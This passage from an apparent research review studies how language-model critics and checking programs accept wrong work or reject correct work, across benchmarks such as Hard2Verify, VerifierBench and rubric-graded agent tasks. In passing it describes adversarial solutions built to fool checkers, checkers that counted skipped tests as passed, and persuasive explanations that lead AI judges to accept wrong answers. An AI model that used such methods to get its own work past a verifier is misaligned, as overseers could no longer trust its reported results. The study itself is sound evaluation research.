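This calculation assumes that model's two equal bell curves, but other models fit each critic's single pair of rates equally well. For example, Llama-3.3-70B might identify 9% of the wrong steps, reject all of those, and treat the rest exactly like correct steps. It would then have no leniency to correct. If it were pushed to reject 5.7% of correct steps, it would detect only about 14% of wrong ones, because it would be no more likely to reject the wrong steps it had failed to identify than the correct ones.

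Process reward models offer a partial check on whether leniency explains poor scores, because their thresholds are adjustable. Pandit and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 on half of the solutions and kept the one with the best combined score on three tasks. The best of these models still reached a balanced F1 of only 60.3 on the step task, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B reached 35.5. A threshold chosen for the step task alone might have done better, but leniency is unlikely to explain poor scores after this tuning.

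The annotators and critics also had different instructions. Annotators had to mark omitted cases and unfounded leaps as errors. The critics' prompt told them to reject steps that were incorrect, inconsistent with earlier steps or based on an earlier error, but didn't mention missing cases or insufficient justification. A critic could therefore have detected the gap in the case analysis above and still accepted the step under its instructions. Researchers could look for this by reading the critics' explanations of accepted errors, but Pandit and colleagues describe only two such cases. Seed-OSS-36B's explanation didn't mention the polynomial error, which suggests that the model couldn't detect it, although a written explanation may leave out things that influenced the verdict.

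Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, because they had the same critics judge each Hard2Verify solution many times. They first changed the benchmark's labels for five solutions from correct to flawed. A single check by GPT-5-mini rejected 66.3% of the flawed solutions. When GPT-5-mini checked a flawed solution 16 times, all 16 checks rejected it in 50.9% of cases, and at least one did in 82.9%. It rejected no correct solutions, even when one rejection among the 16 checks was enough to reject a solution.

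For about a third of the flawed solutions, GPT-5-mini rejected the same solution in some checks and accepted it in others, so a single acceptance doesn't show that it couldn't detect the error. The roughly 17% that passed all 16 checks are more likely to contain errors it couldn't detect. Repeated checking makes a critic stricter, but each check also follows a different line of reasoning and may examine different steps, so the gain from repetition could come from a wider search. Longer reasoning could help for the same reason, and the cause is harder to identify because Pandit and colleagues report only the combined F1 for the shorter settings.

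The share of correct solutions that strict checking rejected also varied. When gpt-oss-120B checked each solution 16 times and rejected it if it objected even once, it almost always rejected more than 5% of the correct solutions.

Nie and colleagues also tested judging an error separately from finding one. They gave gpt-oss-120B a specific proposed error and asked whether it was real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. On research-level proofs, the area under the curve was 0.90 for this task and 0.68 for judging whole solutions, where 0.5 is chance. This measure doesn't depend on the cut-off for accepting a solution, so leniency can't explain the difference. Much of the critic's difficulty seems to be in finding errors. However, a language model proposed the errors, so the result doesn't cover errors that no model proposed.

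Both critics that Nie and colleagues tested rank well above GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B on Hard2Verify. Collecting repeated or graded verdicts from these two weaker models would directly test whether they are lenient as well as unable to spot errors. Later small models do much better. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4 mini caught around 90% of the wrong steps when they pooled all the flags from eight checks.

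## Critics that reject correct work, and what sets the balance

Every critic in the main Hard2Verify table accepts wrong steps more often than it rejects correct ones. Other critics reject correct work more often than they accept flawed work. On ProcessBench, Llama-3-8B rejected 92% of the correct GSM8K solutions. The largest set of such errors comes from models that write programs to check work instead of reading it themselves.

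### Programs that check agents' work

An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task, such as canceling a booking or repairing software. Most such tasks have many valid solutions, so comparing the result with one stored answer is not enough. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write a checking program for each of 222 tasks. The models saw each task's instructions and could use its environment, but did not see the solutions their programs would later judge.

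Of those hidden solutions, 1,566 were valid and 3,427 were invalid. Most of the valid ones were variants of a reference solution, and 798 of the invalid ones were attacks designed to fool a checker. Yin and colleagues first audited the tasks' original checkers and dropped 45 of 267 tasks because of faults they found. In 35 of those tasks, the original checker had counted skipped tests as passed.

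The 19 models' programs accepted between 21% and 70% of the valid solutions and rejected between 79% and 96% of the invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra's programs had the best combined score, accepting 67% of valid solutions and rejecting 95% of invalid ones. On average, the models' programs accepted 79% of valid solutions when they checked which functions an agent had called, 40% when they checked changes to code, and 28% when they checked the final state of the agent's environment.

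Some valid solutions went unaccepted because the program checking them crashed or ran out of time, so they are not false rejections. Explicit rejections made up 57% to 100% of the unaccepted valid solutions, depending on the model.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was evaluated on both tests, erred towards accepting solutions when it read them for Hard2Verify. In VerifierBench, its programs failed to reject 18% of invalid solutions and failed to accept 68% of valid ones. The two tests cover different subjects, but the reversal suggests that a model's bias towards accepting or rejecting solutions is not the same for every kind of checking.

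### Why programs reject valid solutions

A critic that reads a solution can follow an unusual method and see whether it works. Whoever writes a checking program has to decide what counts as valid before seeing any solution, and must separate what the task requires from what a typical solution happens to contain. A solution usually has to meet all of the program's conditions, so one unnecessary condition is enough to reject a correct solution, and oversights in writing the program tend to have this effect. Reading critics usually accept a step unless they find something wrong with it, so when they overlook something, they tend to accept flawed work.

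In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted tools left out a harmless query that looks up a customer's past disputes. In a shopping task, the program it wrote also rejected all nine valid solutions, because it identified office items with a list of keywords that did not include headphones.

A mistake like this often affects every solution to the task. In the records that Yin and colleagues analyzed for nine models, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution, valid or invalid. In separate runs of GPT-6 Astra, about a third of the programs did this, and they produced about 94% of its false rejections. This implies its other programs rejected only about 3% of valid solutions. If the same proportions hold in the main test, the programs there that didn't reject everything failed to reject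 about 8% of invalid solutions, so they leaned slightly towards accepting solutions.

The low acceptance rates therefore don't come from a uniformly strict standard. A program that rejects everything can't tell correct solutions from flawed ones on its task, and its author has to find and remove the faulty condition.

The models could test their programs before submitting them. Yin and colleagues examined 16 programs with unnecessary conditions. For eight of them, the model had tried only solutions that the unnecessary condition allowed. For the other eight, none of its tests had shown a valid solution passing. Yin and colleagues chose these programs to explain known failures, so the even split does not show how common each problem is.

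Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe a similar result in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. In one audit, 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote for coding tasks were defective and rejected the reference solution. Existing test suites more often accept wrong programs, because they cover only some of the requirements. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker tends to accept wrong work or reject correct work depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it is a program or a model. A checker accepts wrong work when it tests too few conditions, and rejects correct work when it tests conditions that the task does not impose.

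### Opposite results in mathematics

Gupta and Joshi also report that model-based verifiers tend to accept answers. They cite a language model that checked answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with a false acceptance rate of 33.6% and a false rejection rate of 16.2%. The figures come from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a different paper from the study of multimodal judges.

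El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, found the opposite balance in AceMath-7B-RM, an Nvidia reward model that scores whole solutions. The model accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. They also tested two other reward models, one of them on programs. The last two columns below are calculated from the published error rates, and a lower c means the critic accepts more readily.

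| Critic | Work judged | False acceptance | False rejection | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model verifier | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 1.4 | −0.3 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K, altered numbers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | GSM8K, altered numbers | 21.6% | 32.4% | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | APPS programs, inserted bugs | 53.0% | 23.3% | 0.7 | −0.4 |

El Mansouri and colleagues set aside about 1,500 GSM8K training examples to estimate these rates. They kept half of the correct answers and made the other half wrong by changing numbers. AceMath-7B-RM would probably accept more than 2% of natural errors, which tend to be harder to notice than altered numbers. But Llama3.1-8B-ORM accepted more than a fifth of the altered answers, so those errors were not trivial to spot.

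The 39.2% is calculated only from correct answers, so the altered ones do not affect it. Difficulty is also an unlikely explanation, because false rejections become more common on hard problems and GSM8K problems are easy.

The problems, the kind of critic and the source of the errors all differ in the comparison with MATH-500, so it can't show why the balance reverses. It does show that critics of mathematical work don't always lean towards acceptance. The three reward models also differ from one another, which is evidence that the type of critic doesn't explain the lean.

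### Grading agents with a rubric

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents' work that a critic grades against a rubric, a list of criteria the work either meets or fails. The study used 24 investment-banking tasks with 2,464 criteria in all. Two bankers judged every criterion and agreed on 92% of them, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels. The agents had met 66% of the criteria.

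Dücker and colleagues treat "unmet" as the positive class. Their false positives are therefore over-rejections, in which the critic marks a satisfied criterion as unmet, and their false negatives are over-acceptances. Their F1 combines precision and recall for unmet criteria, so it differs from balanced F1.

The study's own critic, Gandalf, is an agent that opens the submitted files and decides which checks to run. Replacing its underlying model, Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-6.1-Sol removed 92 over-acceptances from each run through the tasks but added 155 over-rejections. F1 fell by 0.015, with a 95% interval from −0.044 to 0.013, so the study does not establish a difference. The error rates in this table are calculated from the published counts.

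| Gandalf's model | False acceptance | False rejection | F1 | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.8% | 6.8% | 0.864 | 2.6 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.5% | 9.5% | 0.892 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 2.7% | 16.3% | 0.849 | 2.9 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-6.1-Sol have similar F1 scores, although Gemini 3 Flash accepts five times as many unmet criteria. GPT-6.1-Sol also has somewhat higher discriminability, but its F1 is no better because it rejects more satisfied criteria. Satisfied criteria are twice as common as unmet ones, so a one-point rise in the false rejection rate produces more mistakes than a one-point rise in the false acceptance rate.

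The evidence a critic is given can also affect whether it leans toward rejecting or accepting. In a second test, Dücker and colleagues compared several critics built on Gemini 3 Flash, using 396 criteria for personal tasks such as managing a calendar. Archipelago, which was given a snapshot of what changed in the files, rejected half of the satisfied criteria and accepted 3% of the unmet ones. AutoRubric, which was given the record of the agent's actions, rejected 4% of the satisfied criteria and accepted 10% of the unmet ones.

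Dücker and colleagues suggest that the snapshots leave out some of what the agent's tools did, such as sending a message. A critic that has to confirm that the agent sent a message may answer no when it can't find one, whereas a critic looking for errors in a proof accepts the proof when it finds none. A lack of evidence could therefore lead a critic to reject or accept work, depending on what it has to establish.

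### What changes the balance

Moving a score threshold changes only the decision criterion, as long as the signal detection model holds. Under that model, a threshold midway between the two average scores would give AceMath-7B-RM error rates of about 12% on both correct and altered answers. A threshold that rejected only 5% of correct answers would accept about 25% of altered ones. The same reward model could therefore make more errors of either kind, depending on the threshold, and its 39.2% false rejection rate partly reflects the threshold El Mansouri and colleagues chose. A threshold chosen on one set of problems can also be wrong for another, as Skywork-PRM-7B's was on ProcessBench.

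The wording of a prompt can have a similar effect. Dücker and colleagues gave Gandalf extra guidance on banking conventions and on how to inspect the files. Gandalf then marked criteria as unmet 2.2 percentage points more often, with no clear change in F1. In each run, it caught roughly 20 more unmet criteria and rejected roughly 34 more satisfied ones, so the share it rejected rose by about two points in both groups. We would expect this pattern if the guidance changed only the decision criterion. The experiment did not directly test telling a critic to be stricter. A prompt could also improve discriminability by telling the critic what to look for, such as the missing cases that Pandit and colleagues' prompt did not mention.

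Requiring solutions to take a particular form can make a critic worse at telling valid solutions from invalid ones. For a task about canceling a booking, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote a checking program that required the text of the agent's function calls to be valid JSON, and it rejected all seven valid solutions. Another program by the same model, without this requirement, accepted all seven. Both programs rejected all 20 invalid solutions, so the JSON requirement caught no additional ones.

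Requiring a formal proof should make it much easier to tell sound reasoning from flawed reasoning. Lean, a program that checks proofs written in its own language, accepts a proof only if it establishes the formal statement, but it does not check whether that statement matches the original problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translated answers into Lean before proving them, and about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong. The requirement also excludes correct informal proofs that nobody manages to translate into Lean.

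A reference answer gives the critic new information, so it should raise discriminability, at least for the final answer. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker that compared answers with a key accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. It beat the language-model verifier on both rates, but the two differed in using fixed rules or a model as well as in access to the key. Rule-based checkers mostly fail by not recognizing equivalent answers. Their average false rejection rates are 7% to 14% in mathematics but 42% to 65% on general science questions. These errors also depend on the matching rules, and four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted from 54% to 95% of the same correct rewrites. Loose numerical tolerances can let wrong answers through, and one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

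The 2025 paper by Cai and colleagues mentions a much higher "false negative" rate of 38% for rule-based checkers. That rate comes from an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% of which were correct. It is the share of rejections that were mistaken, so it can't be compared with a false rejection rate.

The effect of changing the model depends on the system around it. In Gandalf, replacing Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-5.4 raised both discriminability and F1. In Archipelago, the same replacement removed 27 over-acceptances per run but added 238 over-rejections, and F1 fell from 0.852 to 0.765.

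Yin and colleagues found similar differences when they changed the harness, the software that manages a model's tool use. Moving Claude Opus 4.8 from their common harness to Claude Code made its programs better at both accepting valid solutions and rejecting invalid ones. Moving Qwen3.7 Plus to Codex raised its rejection of invalid solutions from 83% to 92% but lowered its acceptance of valid ones from 58% to 34%. More reasoning did not reliably help programs tell valid solutions from invalid ones either. On the function-call tasks in the common harness, raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high led its programs to accept 63 more valid solutions, but also 128 more invalid ones, and corrected only three earlier false acceptances.

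## Errors by stronger solvers are harder to catch

A critic's error rates also depend on which model wrote the work. On Hard2Verify, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 missed far more of the stronger solvers' errors than of its own. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied this effect with many more models and varied the solver, the critic and the problem difficulty separately.

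### Fifteen models as solvers and critics

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each as both solver and critic. The problems covered three domains. Mathematics had 2,347 problems, from grade-school exercises to competition questions. The domain they call knowledge had 1,196 college-level multiple-choice questions, and the one they call natural-language reasoning had 901 questions that mostly test logic and careful reading.

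Each of the 15 models attempted every problem 64 times, and a solution counted as correct if its final answer was right. A model's strength as a solver is the share of its attempts that were correct, and a problem's easiness is the average share of correct attempts on it across all models. The critics then judged eight of each solver's 64 solutions to each problem, four correct and four wrong where the solver had produced enough of each. They wrote an explanation and a verdict without seeing the answer key.

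Strong solvers fail mostly on hard problems, while weak ones also fail on easy problems, so a simple comparison of their errors would mix up solver strength with problem difficulty. To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues calculated detection rates only on problems that every solver got wrong at least once, using one wrong solution per solver for each problem. They matched the correct solutions in the same way.

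### Detection falls as the solver improves

On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B, a stronger solver. As solvers improved, nearly all the critics accepted a larger share of their wrong solutions in all three domains. The share of correct solutions they accepted also rose, but much less, because most critics already accepted over 70% of the weaker solvers' correct solutions.

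Qwen2.5-72B accepts 83% of Qwen3-32B's incorrect solutions, so its approval is very weak evidence that a Qwen3-32B solution is correct. Even if it accepted every correct solution, its approval would multiply the odds of correctness by only 1.2. For Llama-3.1-8B's solutions, the limit is about 3.1.

The pattern held with other prompts and critics. Zhou and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-72B check solutions step by step, or solve each problem itself before judging, and detection still fell as the solvers improved. It also fell when the critic was the much larger Qwen3-235B, or a Qwen3 model that reasons at length before it answers.

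### Early mistakes followed by consistent reasoning

Zhou and colleagues suggest that weak solvers reveal their errors by contradicting themselves, while strong solvers make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it. They illustrate this with a problem that asks for the probability that two numbers have an even sum, when two people each pick one at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The sum is even if both numbers are odd, which has probability 25/36, or if both are 2, which has probability 1/36, so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

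Llama-3.1-8B correctly listed these two cases and noted that the sum is odd if exactly one person picks 2. It then added the probabilities of all three cases and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the critic, found that the solver had included the odd case, rejected the solution and calculated the correct answer.

GPT-4o made a different mistake on the same problem. It claimed that both numbers must be odd because there is only one even prime, but both people could pick 2. The rest of its solution followed correctly from that claim and gave 25/36 as the answer. Qwen2.5-72B had found the right answer when it checked Llama-3.1-8B's work, yet it accepted GPT-4o's orderly-looking solution and repeated the false claim in its explanation.

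This is only one example, so Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong solutions for obvious errors (contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers). It found these errors less often as the solvers improved. But GPT-4.1-mini is itself a language-model critic, so it may also miss more of the stronger solvers' mistakes. A more direct test would take wrong solutions from the same solver and compare detection rates for those with and without obvious errors.

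Tests of which errors critics miss provide some support for the explanation. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on reasoning about images with deliberately inserted errors. All six had more trouble detecting omissions than inconsistencies. GPT-4o's mistake in the primes problem was an omission, and Llama-3.1-8B's was an inconsistency.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) gives more mixed evidence. A poor choice of strategy accounted for 44% of GPT-5.5's failed proofs but only 27% of those by Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a weaker model. Errors in reasoning and structure were more common in the weaker model's proofs. This fits the idea that stronger solvers make fewer superficial mistakes. But when the two models acted as critics, nearly 90% of the flawed proofs they accepted contained errors in reasoning or structure, so critics also miss many of the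 kinds of errors that weaker solvers make more often.

### Other possible causes of the drop

Mistakes in the answer keys could exaggerate the effect. If the answer key for a problem is wrong, a strong solver's correct answers count as errors, and a critic that accepts them appears to miss errors. Such a problem would usually pass the matching rule, because every solver would appear to have failed it.

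This could explain the whole drop only if the labels were extremely poor. If Qwen2.5-72B actually detected 68% of Qwen3-32B's errors and rejected 5% of its correct solutions, about 81% of the solutions labelled wrong would have to be correct for the measured detection rate to fall to 17%. Zhou and colleagues also used several programs and two language models to recheck answers that the first program had marked wrong. This should have caught many correct answers in an unusual format, but it would not have caught mistakes in the answer keys.

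Strong models may also make the same mistakes. A critic that solves the problem and arrives at the solver's wrong answer will probably accept the solution, however well the solver explains it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that, when choosing the better of two answers, a group of GPT, Claude and Grok models shared more of their errors than a group of open models did. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 agreed on false statements more often than they would by chance.

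Shared mistakes probably don't fully explain why stronger solvers' errors are harder to catch, because weak critics also detect fewer of them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of the frontier and open models, so a weak critic should seldom make the same mistake as a strong solver.

The drop from 68% to 17% may be larger than usual because Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B belong to the same model family. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that critics work particularly well on solvers from other families. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found on medical images that critics can also favour their own errors, even after allowing for differences between solvers. But critics from other families also missed more of the strong solvers' errors, so being in the same family can't explain the general pattern.

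### Hard problems lead to more false rejections

Zhou and colleagues also divided the problems into four equal groups by difficulty. In every domain, critics accepted more of the correct solutions on easier problems. Most critics' detection rates showed no clear trend with difficulty, but the two critics that reasoned at length also detected more of the errors on easier problems.

Critics often solve a problem themselves and compare their answer with the solver's. When the problem is hard, the critic's answer is more likely to be wrong, and the critic may then reject a correct solution. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to have the same contents. After Alice's move, two of the six balls in Bob's bag are the color she moved,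 and he must return one of those two, so the probability is 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B gave this answer. GPT-4o, as the critic, also counted two balls out of six that would work, but then gave 1/5 as the answer and rejected the solution.

To see how common this was, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini examine GPT-4o's explanations. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own attempt to solve the problem. This share grew with difficulty. They measured only false rejections, so we don't know how often GPT-4o made such mistakes and still accepted a correct solution.

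Some of the other false rejections may be justified. The labels depend on final answers, and the ProcessBench annotators found that solutions to hard problems more often reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. A critic that noticed the faulty reasoning would appear to reject more correct solutions as the problems became harder.

A case from Zhou and colleagues shows how this can happen. The question is whether certain premises, including "Platypuses are mammals", imply that platypuses are reptiles. Llama-3.1-8B answered "Uncertain", which matches the key. The critic, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected the solution on the grounds that the answer should be "No". But the solution was unsound even though its answer matched the key, because Llama-3.1-8B had also written that calling platypuses reptiles contradicts the premises, which supports "No".

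A critic that judges solutions by comparing their answers with its own can do worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options, and the critic always picks a wrong one and accepts only solutions that picked the same option. It will reject every correct solution. If wrong solutions are split evenly between the two wrong options, it will also accept half of them, for a balanced accuracy of 0.25. Zhou and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why balanced accuracy fell below 0.5 on hard natural-language questions. With ten options, the same critic would reject eight ninths of the wrong solutions and score 0.44.

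This habit may also explain why detection did not fall on harder problems. A critic that gets the wrong answer itself will still reject most other wrong answers, especially when there are many possible answers. But on ProcessBench, where a critic must also name the first wrong step, GPT-4o scored lower on wrong solutions to harder problems. Some of the detections that Zhou and colleagues count may therefore be rejections for the wrong reason.

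### When better problem solvers are better critics

On average across all problems, models that solved more were also better critics. This relationship varied with problem difficulty, as this table shows.

| Share of all models' attempts that were correct | How balanced accuracy changed with the critic's problem-solving ability |
|---|---|
| 10–30% (hard) | Levelled off at about 0.65 in mathematics; no improvement in the other domains |
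| 40–50% (medium) | Rose steadily, with a correlation above 0.9 |
| 80–90% (easy) | Rose steadily, then sharply among critics that solved more than about 90% of the problems |

On mathematics problems where 20% to 30% of attempts were correct, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7 when judging solutions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that critics need some minimum level of ability to judge hard problems reliably. The best models in the study solved only about 60% of these problems, so the results don't cover models above that level.

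Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, but their balanced accuracies on those problems differed by about 0.1. Evidently, a model that can solve a problem can still miss wrong solutions to it, as the primes case also showed.

### GPT-4o and a 7B critic on strong solvers' work

Zhou and colleagues then measured how much the share of correct solutions rose when they kept only those a critic accepted. With strong solvers, it rose by at most about 10 percentage points, and GPT-4o had little advantage over Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. Both critics detected a smaller share of errors as the solvers improved, and the gap between them narrowed. On natural-language reasoning, both detected less than half of the strongest solver's errors, and Qwen2.5-7B detected more than GPT-4o.

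Critics improve a strong solver's accuracy less, partly because it makes few errors for them to remove. On a set of 181 mathematics problems, 93.8% of Qwen3-4B's solutions were correct. Filtering with GPT-4o raised this to 95.4%, a gain of 1.6 points out of a possible 6.2. The falling detection rates are better evidence that strong solvers' errors are harder to catch, since detection rates don't depend on how many errors there are.

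Weaker solvers benefited more from filtering. On the same 181 problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points ahead of Gemma2-9B, and filtering both models' solutions with GPT-4o reduced that lead to 2.5 points. The critic removed more of the smaller model's errors because they were more common and easier to detect. Across all problems in each domain, filtering usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger solver.

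### Evidence from newer models

All the models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and the solvers did not use extended reasoning. The closest test of stronger solvers is Hard2Verify, in which Pandit and colleagues compared three critics. All three also detected the weakest solver's errors most often, but the difference was at most seven points for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 51 for Qwen2.5-72B. A strong critic's detection rate may therefore fall much less when the solver improves, although three solvers are too few to establish this.

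GPT-5's high detection rate on Hard2Verify also suggests that not all critics level off on hard problems. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) supports this. It found that small open models had false acceptance rates 13.3 points higher on average than frontier models, while their false rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points.

How much a critic's strength relative to the solver matters also depends on the task. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) used one model's disagreement with another to identify wrong answers. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, this worked better the stronger the checking model was relative to the solver. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the gap in strength made no clear difference, and pairs of same-size models from different families did best. A critic may need to know more than the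 solver to check a recalled fact, but this can matter less when the possible answers are listed.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a theoretical paper on using several checks in a row, treats the effect of solver strength as established, but it cites Zhou and colleagues for this, so it is not independent confirmation. It concludes that developers should measure a critic's false acceptance rate on errors made by the solver it will check.

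## How a plausible explanation helps a wrong answer pass

Strong solvers tend to reason consistently after making a mistake, and critics miss more of their mistakes. The errors themselves could be harder to find. A good explanation could also persuade the critic to accept an answer it would have rejected without one. Comparing solvers can't separate these causes, because a stronger solver makes different errors and also writes better. To show that the writing matters, researchers have to keep the answer fixed and change only the text around it.

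Cai and colleagues used JUPE to test 14 multimodal critics (models that can read images as well as text). A plausible explanation made most of them more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong.

### The same answer with different explanations

The main test has 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that often lead models to describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini answered all of them, getting 84 right and 96 wrong. Each critic judged every answer by itself and with several kinds of accompanying text:

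- **Plain explanation:** 80 to 100 words that GPT-5.4 mini wrote afterwards to justify the answer.
- **Chain of thought:** the reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini wrote while producing the answer.
- **Persuasive explanation:** the same reasoning rewritten with one of 41 techniques, such as compliments, expert endorsements or threats.
- **Empty explanation:** a fixed paragraph of general remarks that supports no particular answer.
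- **Mismatched explanation:** a chain of thought for a different question on the same subject.

One example question is which country on a chart ends with the second-lowest GDP per capita. The plain explanation is that Pakistan's line ends lowest and Ethiopia's ends just above it, so the answer must be Ethiopia. The mismatched explanation is about a change in Tajikistan's disease burden.

The table gives averages over the 14 critics. The last two columns show changes from the condition with no explanation. A negative change in c means critics accept more readily.

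| Text with the answer | False acceptance | False rejection | Change in c | Change in d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain | 70.3% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Chain of thought | 71.4% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive | 70.1% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Empty | 54.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched | 25.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

Critics rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation and about 29% when they saw a plausible one. Even when a critic had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", it accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time after seeing a plausible explanation, compared with 10% for the empty text.

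The critics also rejected about half as many correct answers, which is why the decision criterion (c) moved clearly while discriminability (d') did not. For all three plausible explanations, the 95% interval for the change in c excludes zero, and the interval for the change in d' includes it. But the d' intervals are wide. The one for plain explanations runs from −0.16 to +0.26, and the critics' average rates correspond to a d' of only about 0.5 to begin with. The explanations may therefore have made critics somewhat better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

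With a plain explanation, the average critic accepted about 12 more of the 96 wrong answers, but also about 9 more of the 84 correct ones. The net effect was only about three more mistakes in 180 verdicts, so accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3%.

### What gives an explanation its effect

Persuasive rhetoric added nothing, on average, to a plain explanation. Cai and colleagues had three models rate how much rhetoric each technique produced, and the ratings didn't correlate with the loss of detection. Threats, rated highest, reduced rejection of wrong answers by 15.2 points, and a dense presentation of information, rated lowest, reduced it by 14.4. All 41 techniques kept the original, plausible reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show what rhetoric would do without it.

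An explanation apparently has to support the particular answer to help it pass, and an irrelevant one counts against a correct answer. Adding text is not enough, since the empty paragraph made critics slightly stricter. Readable prose is not enough either. Human raters gave the mismatched explanations 4.1 out of 5 for readability but only 1.9 for coherence as reasoning about the answer. Critics given these explanations rejected more than half of the correct answers, although they were told to judge the final answer.

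Accurate details can also help a wrong answer pass. In a separate test on 120 everyday scenes, 12 critics rejected 73.0% of wrong answers that had no explanation and 57.5% of those with a plain one. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the wrong answer named, the rejection rate fell to 50.3%. The box correctly marked the object's location but gave no evidence that the object was the right answer.

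Explanations had a larger effect when critics could not check them against the image. When 11 critics were given the real image, a plain explanation reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 43% to 26%. When they were given a blank image, it reduced that share from 60% to 37%, and the share of correct answers they rejected from 54% to 30%.

Knowing the correct answer only partly protected critics from persuasive explanations. GPT-5.4 mini wrote deliberately wrong answers to 70 easy questions. The critics could answer 93% of these questions themselves, but persuasive explanations lowered their rejection rate for wrong answers from 84% to about 77%. As a critic, GPT-5.4 mini answered 98.5% of the easy questions correctly, yet its false acceptance rate rose from 20% to 27%.

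When Gemini 3 Flash wrote the plain explanations instead, rejection of wrong answers fell by 12.4 points, nearly the same as before. The effect was larger when the explanation and answer were presented as one continuous response, which is how solvers usually present their work. In that format, six open-source critics raised their ratings of wrong answers by 23 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 14 when the two were in separate fields.

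### Two critics that resisted

When wrong answers came with a plausible explanation, the eight open-source critics' rejection rate fell by about 20 percentage points. The rate fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary critics and rose for the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna.

Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and between 63.5% and 67.7% with one, depending on the explanation. Its criterion rose by 0.11 or 0.12 with every plausible explanation, and by the same amount with the empty one. It seems to have become slightly stricter whenever there was more text, whether or not the text supported the answer. Every critic used the lowest reasoning level available to it, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro that level was "low" rather than "minimal" or none, so some of its resistance could come from the extra reasoning.

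GPT-5.6 Luna's rejection rate for wrong answers rose from 28.1% to between 34.4% and 39.3%. Its d', which measures how well it told right answers from wrong ones, rose by between 0.22 and 0.50 with plausible explanations. It also rose by 0.29 with the empty text, so the information in the explanations can't be the whole cause. But on the everyday scenes, a plain explanation lowered Luna's rejection rate for wrong answers from 75.0% to 70.8%.

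### Warning the critic

Cai and colleagues tried five remedies on ten critics, each consisting of one extra sentence in the instructions. These are the results with persuasive explanations:

| Instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation, no extra sentence | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| Explanation, no extra sentence | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative in accepting | 30.4% | 14.3% |
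| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarize the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

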